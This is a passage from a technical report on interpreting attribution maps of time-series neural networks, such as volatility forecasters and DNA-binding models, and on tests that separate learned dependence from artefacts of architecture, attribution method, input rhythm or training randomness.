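Linear regression helps separate the effects of the data from those of the network. Cortesi and colleagues fitted one by ordinary least squares, which computes the 100 weights directly and has no random start, kernels or pooling. They also fitted LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero.

The first model spreads its weights over many lags, while LASSO keeps only some of them. Their portfolios still behaved almost alike, with turnovers of 0.150 and 0.163 for the most volatile shares. Both calculations are deterministic, so random training cannot explain why they use different lags, and part of the ambiguity comes from the data.

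The error only weakly determines the weights. If volatility is scaled to a variance of 1 and neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.6, moving a weight w from one day to the next changes the best linear forecast by w times the difference between the two days. This raises the squared error by 2 × (1 − 0.6) × w² = 0.8w². For a small weight of 0.01, the increase is 0.00008, compared with a total error of about 0.575. The gap of 0.0021 between the linear regression and the average of three networks is 26 times as large as that increase.

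Test error therefore barely helps to distinguish lag 62 from lag 63. It constrains larger weights better, because the penalty for putting a weight on the wrong lag grows with the square of the weight. Moving a weight of 0.3 from yesterday to the day before would add 0.072 to the error, far more than the differences between these models. This fits the finding that recent lags dominate while smaller peaks vary.

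If the least-squares weights also rise around 63 days, a peak there cannot come from convolution or pooling. If the regression and the network agree on the latest days, that would also support the argument based on route counts. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the network can use nonlinear relationships that the regression misses.

Linear models can also impose patterns on an attribution map. The revised paper includes HAR, a standard volatility model that combines averages over the last day, week and month. HAR's map can change level only after days 1, 5 and 22, and every longer lag scores zero. These steps come from the model's design, so they are not evidence that volatility has a memory of exactly one month.

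### What an unstable map can mean

Much of the variation between these maps may come from real differences between the networks, so each map may be correct for its own network. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), even a perfect explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the set of equally good models, known as the Rashomon set.

The March version stated that the different lag profiles "imply contradictory economic beliefs about the source and stability of volatility". This claim is too strong for the small peaks. If lags 62 and 63 carry nearly the same information, a network that uses one does not contradict a network that uses the other. Two networks would imply different views of volatility if, for example, one reacted to a sudden shock for several weeks and the other for only a few days. Comparing their forecasts after such a shock would show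 this difference more directly than comparing scores lag by lag.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients maps varied with the starting weights and the order of the examples, and explanations became more stable as the training set grew. But the three million records here contain less information than three million independent records would, because they come from only about 6,300 trading days and shares tend to rise and fall together.

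A trader may still need to choose one network, and the choice matters even when the networks' errors are equal. In the revised results, turnover among the most volatile shares ranges from 0.105 for a fully connected network trained with Muon to 0.166 for a transformer trained with SGD, which is 58 percent higher. Their returns relative to risk were almost the same before trading costs, at 0.411 and 0.418. The map of the chosen network can help explain how that network will react to new data. A claim about which past days matter to volatility itself should rest on what all the runs and the linear models have in common, after allowing for any pattern that their designs impose.

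## Which tests separate the explanations, and which of them each case passed

Six tests together can separate the five possible sources of a pattern in an attribution map, although none can do it alone. Thirteen training runs alone were not enough to tell whether the stable peaks in the volatility networks' maps came from training or from the networks' layout.

The table lists the expected result when a pattern has only one cause. The table, the worked examples and the final comparison of cases are original to this report, except where a source is cited.

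| Test | Learned dependence | Architecture-imposed dependence | Method artefact | Rhythm of the input | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the signal within the window | Moves with a detected event, but a forecaster's lag stays fixed | Stays fixed | Changes irregularly | Moves with the signal | No clear result |
| Randomise all the weights | Disappears | Remains | Often remains | Remains | Differs with every draw |
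| Retrain with another layout | Stays at the same lag | Changes as calculated | May change | Stays | Changes even without a new layout |
| Change inputs at peaks and troughs | Larger effect at peaks | Larger effect at peaks | Similar effects | Similar effects | Each network responds at its own peaks |
| Train on planted lags, or on none | Peak only at the planted lag | Same pattern in both | Similar pattern in both | Appears if the series has the rhythm | Moves among interchangeable lags |
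| Repeat over seeds | Usually recurs | Recurs | Noise changes | Recurs | Changes |

The most useful pair of tests is changing the inputs and randomising the weights. If a realistic change to the input has more effect at the map's peaks than at its troughs, the model is more sensitive at the peaks. If the pattern also disappears with random weights, it is learned, and if it remains, it comes from the network's architecture. If changes at the peaks and troughs have similar effects, the pattern comes from the attribution method or from the input's rhythm, and shifting the signal usually shows which.

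The column for the input's rhythm applies to maps that multiply gradients by the input, such as Integrated Gradients. The input can also affect the gradient itself, as in the earlier model that adds up rises. In that case, changes at the peaks do have a larger effect on the output.

### Shifting the signal

This test slides the series through the window one step at a time and computes a map at each position. It then averages the maps twice, first aligned by window position and then aligned by the signal. A ripple caused by the stride stays sharp in the first average and blurs in the second, while a pattern caused by the input's rhythm does the reverse.

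The test must include some shifts that are not multiples of the total stride, which is the product of all the layers' strides. With a total stride of 4, moving the signal by four steps leaves it in the same position relative to the kernels. The ripple then lines up with the signal as before and looks like part of it.

In a forecaster, moving the window cannot distinguish a learned lag from a ripple caused by the network's stride, because both stay at the same position in the window. If the model uses the value 24 hours back, for example, the attribution peak stays at lag 24 wherever the window lies. The test can still rule out the input's rhythm as the cause of the peak.

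Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, ran a version of this test on five datasets. They placed each series at the start, middle or end of a longer window with four channels and filled the rest with random noise. They trained the networks on all three positions and compared the order of the scores within the series. The table gives the average agreement for their temporal convolutional network (TCN), measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Feature permutation exchanges values between examples, and feature ablation replaces them with a fixed value.

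| Dataset | Feature permutation | Feature ablation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Demand | 0.475 | 0.247 | 0.060 |
| Wine | 0.445 | 0.220 | 0.052 |
| Italy Power Demand | 0.001 | −0.004 | 0.192 |
| Two Lead ECG | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Mote Strain | 0.038 | −0.031 | 0.055 |

Most of these values are close to zero. Near-ties could be part of the reason, since in a map with one clear peak and many tiny scores, the order of the tiny scores is almost random. But the ordinary correlation, which depends mostly on the large scores, was also low, between 0.06 and 0.28 for Integrated Gradients. The maps therefore changed substantially with position.

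It is less clear whether the maps were wrong, because the network may really respond differently to the same signal near the end of the window, where the signal has a different number of routes to the output. Balestra and colleagues did not test this by changing the same step of the signal by the same amount at each position and comparing the outputs.

High agreement can also be misleading. The LSTM's Integrated Gradients maps had τ values between 0.77 and 0.95, which Balestra and colleagues attribute to the LSTM's reliance on the last time steps. On Power Demand, the LSTM's highest feature-permutation scores covered only 4 percent of the real series in one position and none of it in the other two.

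### Randomising the weights

This test needs no training. It consists of redrawing all the weights from the initialization distribution, computing a map, and repeating this many times. The derivatives should be squared before averaging, because random weights are negative as often as positive and any ripple would cancel in an average of signed maps. The average squared derivative shows which time steps have more routes to the output. For a kernel of 3 with stride 2, typical derivatives differ between time steps by a ratio of 1.41 to 1.

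This average can still miss a ripple. With a kernel of 2 and a stride of 2, each input step has only one route to the output, so the average is flat, yet each random network has a ripple of period 2 because its two weights differ. Taking the Fourier transform of each map and then averaging the strength at each frequency avoids this problem. Using random noise as the input also removes any rhythm that real data would add.

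*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ran the best-known version of the test, randomising the layers of a trained image classifier one after another, from the output towards the input. Gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, a class activation method, changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through each ReLU, hardly changed. The paper concluded that guided backpropagation is unsuitable for explaining what a model has learned.

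The paper also explains why an untrained network can produce a convincing map. It considers a single convolution followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In one dimension, the gradient is

∂F/∂x(j) = Σ a(j − m) · w(m)

where w(m) are the kernel's weights and a(t) is 1 if the ReLU is on for the window that starts at step t, and 0 otherwise. The gradient changes where the ReLUs switch on or off, which tends to happen where the input changes.

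When the random kernel 0.6, −1.0, 0.3 is applied to the series 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, only the window 1, 1, 3 gives a positive result, 0.5. The gradient map is therefore 0, 0, 0.6, −1.0, 0.3, 0, 0, 0. It correctly shows that the network responds to the jump, although the network has learned nothing. A map that survives randomisation is thus evidence against learned dependence, but it does not prove that the attribution method is faulty.

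Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of task distorted the original results. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, trained and random networks may both respond mainly to the digit, so their maps look alike even if the method is sound. They therefore added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to identify, and both maps differed from the random network's. It also passed when each input was a pair of photographs and only one of them determined the label.

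Their evidence is a set of example maps compared by eye, but the argument applies directly to time series. If a recording contains one spike on a flat background, the attribution maps of a trained and an untrained network may both peak at the spike. The test is more informative on series with several events, only one of which matters.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. The first concerns the similarity score, SSIM, which contains the factor

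(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, the factor equals the correlation. Two maps of unrelated noise score about 0, and only negatively correlated maps can do better. A method can therefore pass by producing noise, and noisy gradient maps have an advantage over smoother ones.

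Their other objection is that randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers trained until the end. If a trained first layer averages each pair of hours, no layer above it can respond to the difference between the two hours, whatever its weights. A correct map must therefore reflect that pairing until the first layer is randomised too. Skip connections preserve even more of the original network's behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes often remained strongly correlated with the original scores.

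They also compared the randomisation results with an occlusion test that replaced image regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than gradient maps and Integrated Gradients on the occlusion test but worse under randomisation.

The critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld say so explicitly but warn that the test for this dependence may be too weak to choose between methods. Löffler and colleagues respond by keeping the test as one of several measures. In their time-series experiments, random maps also scored well on it, as one would expect from Binder and colleagues' argument.

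These objections matter less for tracing a ripple than for ranking attribution methods. Randomising every layer avoids leaving lower layers intact, and looking for a particular period avoids rewarding noise. The comparison of trained and untrained ResNet50s by Muzellec and colleagues is a good example.

### Retraining with another layout

The retraining test starts with a calculation of how the pattern should change if the layout causes it. A ripple caused by a total stride of 4 should repeat every five steps when the stride is 5, and the hump in the middle of the receptive field should widen when the kernels do. Only one property of the layout should change at a time. Each layout needs several training runs, because the difference between layouts has to exceed the difference between runs of the same layout.

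The test fails if the new network's receptive field is too short to cover the lag in question, which may be why the repeat disappeared in the one-layer version of BPNet. Widening the receptive field while changing the stride or dilation would have been more informative.

Studies that compare architectures seem to disagree about how much the choice matters. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) found that architecture affected map quality more than any other factor, while Löffler and colleagues found that it made little difference. The results probably differ because Ismail and colleagues compared LSTMs, transformers and a TCN, while Löffler and colleagues compared two convolutional networks on the classification tasks.

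Those two networks were quite similar. One had four main convolutions with kernels of 7, 5, 3 and 3, and the other had eight convolutions with kernels of 7 or 5. Löffler and colleagues compared quality scores rather than the maps, and two maps can score equally well while peaking at different time steps. They also did not vary the stride. Their result therefore does not rule out an effect of layout on periodic patterns.

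On the engine-noise dataset FordA, networks trained with different regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) had accuracies within about 1 percentage point of each other, but the faithfulness of their maps differed strongly. A retraining test should therefore keep the rest of the training setup fixed.

### Changing the inputs at peaks and troughs

Deletion and insertion tests replace many inputs at once. A better test of a ripple in an attribution map is to change single steps at its peaks and troughs by the same realistic amount and compare the effects on the output. A reasonable amount is the typical error when predicting a step from its neighbours. For example, if hourly temperatures usually lie within half a degree of the mean of the hours before and after, half a degree is a suitable change.

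In a linear strided network, the effects at peaks and troughs differ as the attribution map implies. In the earlier example of a near tie under max pooling, the effects are almost equal.

Redundant inputs can make this test miss real dependence. Suppose a model returns the larger of two readings, both equal to 5. Lowering either reading by 1 leaves the output at 5, but lowering both reduces it to 4. The test therefore has to change time steps in groups as well as one at a time. For a classifier, it is better to record the score before it is converted to a probability, because a probability near 1 can hardly rise even when the score rises a lot.

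Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, show how much the replacement value matters. They tested 12 attribution methods with 23 ways of altering the input, on five datasets and five architectures. Their index ranges from 0 to 1 and is high if, in most series, removing the highest-scoring regions first has a clearly different effect from removing the lowest-scoring regions first. The table gives the replacement that produced the highest index for six combinations, with each region covering 2.5 percent of the series. ECG1 contains fetal heartbeats, and Wafer measurements from chip production.

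| Dataset and network | Replacement with the highest index | Index |
|---|---|---|
| FordA, ResNet | Straight line between the neighbouring values | 0.453 |
| FordB (like FordA, with more noise), ResNet | Mean of the region | 0.526 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Laplace filter, which keeps only changes of slope | 0.460 |
| ECG1, ResNet | Copy of the preceding stretch | 0.813 |
| ECG1, LSTM | Copy of the nearest values on both sides | 0.772 |
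| ECG1, Inception | Zero or the mean of the series (tied) | 0.716 |

The best replacement differed even between ResNet and Inception, two convolutional networks with similar accuracy on the same heartbeats. Šimić and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on different features because their kernel sizes differed. The best replacement also varied with the class and the region size.

A poorly chosen replacement value can hide all differences between methods. For one ResNet trained on FordA, filling each region with the last value before it gave an index of 0.451 for feature ablation, 0.222 for Integrated Gradients and 0.009 for random scores. With a value 100 times as far from zero as the largest measurement, every method scored 0.000, because such a value disrupts the network wherever it occurs.

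Šimić and colleagues recommend using several replacements and giving more weight to those with a high index. This rule selects the replacements that best separate high scores from low ones, which are not necessarily the most realistic. It may also favour feature ablation, which ranked best overall and also works by replacing values.

The index never exceeded 0.006 on an untrained ResNet, and the researchers concluded that it correctly reflects the absence of learning. But the index also depends on how much the class probability changes, and an untrained network's probability may hardly change. If removing high-scoring regions first had the larger effect in every series, but by only 0.003 on the scale of the index, the result would still be 0.006. The check therefore does not show that an untrained network's maps are noise, or that its architecture favours no time steps.

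In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim replaced more and more high-scoring time steps until a convolutional network changed its predicted class, and measured the distance between the original and altered series. The distance matters because an attribution method that needs only a few changed steps looks less impressive if each step moved far outside its normal range.

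### Training on a planted lag, or on none

Researchers who generate their own data know in advance which lags are useful. They can train a network on a series in which only lag 24 helps the forecast, then check whether the map peaks there. They can also run two controls with no useful lag. The first shuffles the training targets, which keeps the input's rhythm but removes its relation to the targets. The second uses random noise as input, which removes the rhythm as well. A peak that appears only in the first control comes from the input's rhythm, and a peak in both comes from the network's architecture or the attribution method.

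*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested image classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which had memorised more than 95 percent of the training examples. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of classifiers trained on the true labels. Maps that multiply by the input changed sign in places but still clearly showed the digit in the image. A forecaster trained on shuffled targets may always predict the mean and have a gradient near zero, so the comparison should use the shape of the maps rather than their magnitude.

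Ismail and colleagues made artificial data with 50 channels and 50 time steps, raising the values in chosen cells for one class and lowering them for the other. They analysed networks with more than 95 percent accuracy. Most attribution methods found the right time steps but not which channels mattered at those steps. For a TCN, gradient maps had an average precision of 0.331 when the informative cells formed a block in the middle and 0.225 when the block moved (1 is perfect).

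Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, masks one time step at a time and measures how much the whole map changes. It then does the same for each channel and multiplies the two results. This raised the precision to 0.399 and 0.335. The TCN's maps were also easy to read in a few examples where the same data entered as a single series. That is encouraging for forecasters with one input channel, but it is weak evidence.

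Šimić and colleagues object that a network may need only a fraction of the planted values, in which case a correct map will miss the rest. This problem is serious for a block of many informative cells but smaller for a single lag, which the network has to use to forecast well. Ismail and colleagues also measured how quickly accuracy fell as they replaced high-scoring values with new ones from the same process. In most cases, the methods with the steepest fall were the worst at finding the planted cells, so the two measures can disagree even when the replacement values are realistic.

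A planted lag can also disappear from an averaged map. Mysore (2026), in *Temporal Functional Circuits*, tests a non-convolutional forecaster on a simulated series that follows one of two rules:

x(t) = 0.6 x(t − 1) − 0.3 x(t − 2) + noise, if x(t − 1) is positive

x(t) = −0.4 x(t − 1) + 0.5 x(t − 2) + noise, otherwise

If both rules applied equally often, a perfect forecaster's average gradient would be only 0.1 at each lag, but maps for single inputs, or averages of the absolute scores, would show the dependence clearly.

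### Repeating the training

A median taken lag by lag can hide a peak that moves between runs, so it helps to record where the highest distant peak falls in each run. If the positions fall within a few days of each other, the networks may be using interchangeable lags. If they are spread over the whole window, the peaks are probably noise.

The number of runs needed depends on the data. Across five ResNets, the highest index that Šimić and colleagues obtained had a standard deviation of 0.019 on FordA but 0.16 on Wafer. A five-run average therefore has a standard error of about 0.008 on FordA and 0.07 on Wafer.

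Balestra and colleagues probably measured this variation unintentionally. They swapped the channel that contained the real series with a noise channel, trained new networks and compared the maps. For the TCN, τ ranged from 0.07 to 0.68, and they concluded that the maps were not robust to channel order. But a convolution adds up all its input channels, so their order affects only which random starting weights each one gets. Retraining with the same order and a new seed might have changed the maps just as much.

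### A daily lag in a network with a total stride of 4

Suppose a forecaster takes in 120 hourly values and has learned to use the values from 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120 hours back. Its total stride of 4 adds a ripple to the gradient map, and in the worst alignment the ripple also peaks at lag 24.

Peaks that repeat every 24 hours contain waves at 1/24, 2/24, 3/24 and so on, in cycles per hour. The sixth, 6/24 = 1/4, is also the frequency of the ripple, so a strong wave at 1/4 could come from either pattern. The ripple has 30 peaks in the window and the daily pattern has only five, so a ripple one-sixth as high contributes just as much at that frequency.

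In the table, daily peaks have height 1 and ripple peaks have height 0.5. The last three columns give the strength of each wave relative to the daily pattern alone.

| Map | Lag 20 | Lag 24 | Lag 28 | 1/24 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily pattern only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ripple only, total stride 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Both, total stride 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
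| Both, total stride 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 |

The combined map has a wave at 1/24 cycles per hour, which a ripple that repeats every four hours lacks. The two also differ in their peaks at lags 20, 24 and 28. A ripple alone is equally high at all three, but in the combined map the peak at lag 24 is higher than the other two by exactly the size of the learned part.

Retraining with a total stride of 5 confirms the result. The ripple then has frequencies of 1/5 and 2/5, neither of which is a multiple of 1/24, and its peaks move to lags 20, 25 and 30. A stride of 6 would not separate the ripple from a daily cycle, since 1/6 = 4/24. A stride of 7 would, but it would not separate the ripple from a weekly cycle.

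To change only the stride, the network could have a first layer with a kernel of 7 and a stride of 4 or 5, followed by layers with a stride of 1. Away from the ends of the input, the number of routes from each hour through the first layer then repeats as 2, 2, 2, 1 for a stride of 4, or as 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 for a stride of 5, so every hour is still covered.

The map's frequencies help less if the model uses only the value 24 hours back, because a single peak contains all frequencies equally, including 1/5. In that case, only the comparison of neighbouring lags still works. If the attribution method multiplies by the input, a wave at 1/24 can also come from the input's daily cycle. Using the plain gradient avoids this. Raising the values at lags 20, 24 and 28 by the same realistic amount then shows whether the forecast depends on them as the map implies.

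### The six cases compared

The next table shows which tests the studies behind each case ran on its pattern. "Partly" means they ran a related test that leaves some explanations open.

| Case | Shift | Random weights | Other layout | Input changes | Planted data | Several runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripples in image classifiers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Effects of depth | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
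| Grocery sales | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Hand-built network | By calculation | Not applicable | Not applicable | By calculation | Known weights instead | Not applicable |
| DNA binding | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share-price volatility | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |

The image experiments give the best evidence that a ripple comes from the network's layout, since it appeared in untrained networks and changed with the pooling and its stride. But they include no comparison of single pixels at the ripple's peaks and troughs, so we cannot tell how much of it is real sensitivity to the input and how much is an artefact of the attribution method.

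For depth, tests on random networks confirmed that the network's layout concentrates influence in the middle of the receptive field. The source of the noise is less settled. Smilkov and colleagues used a slightly altered picture and Kim and colleagues used a random corner, but both tested it only partially, because they examined gradients and not how realistic changes to the input affect the output.

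The grocery forecaster passed its deletion and insertion tests, but the source of its pattern is the least certain of the six cases. Maps of untrained copies would take little computation to make. In the simplified network with outputs averaged over time, the route counts imply a typical derivative about 26 times as large for the oldest day as for the latest, and the trained network's map can be compared with that slope.

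In the hand-built network, the calculation shows that the ripple's period comes from the input wave. The researchers set every weight, so tests of training do not apply.

The Nanog repeat is the strongest case of learned dependence because it passed two tests, repeated runs and moving motifs in the model's input. No maps from a model with random weights are available, but the comparison of the four proteins partly makes up for this. The main missing test is an edit in living cells that changes the spacing between motifs.

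The route counts suggest that the volatility networks learned to rely on recent days, but the smaller peaks at distant days did not pass the repeated-runs test. Training the same convolutional network on simulated volatility with a planted 63-day lag would show whether it can recover that exact lag or spreads its reliance over neighbouring days.
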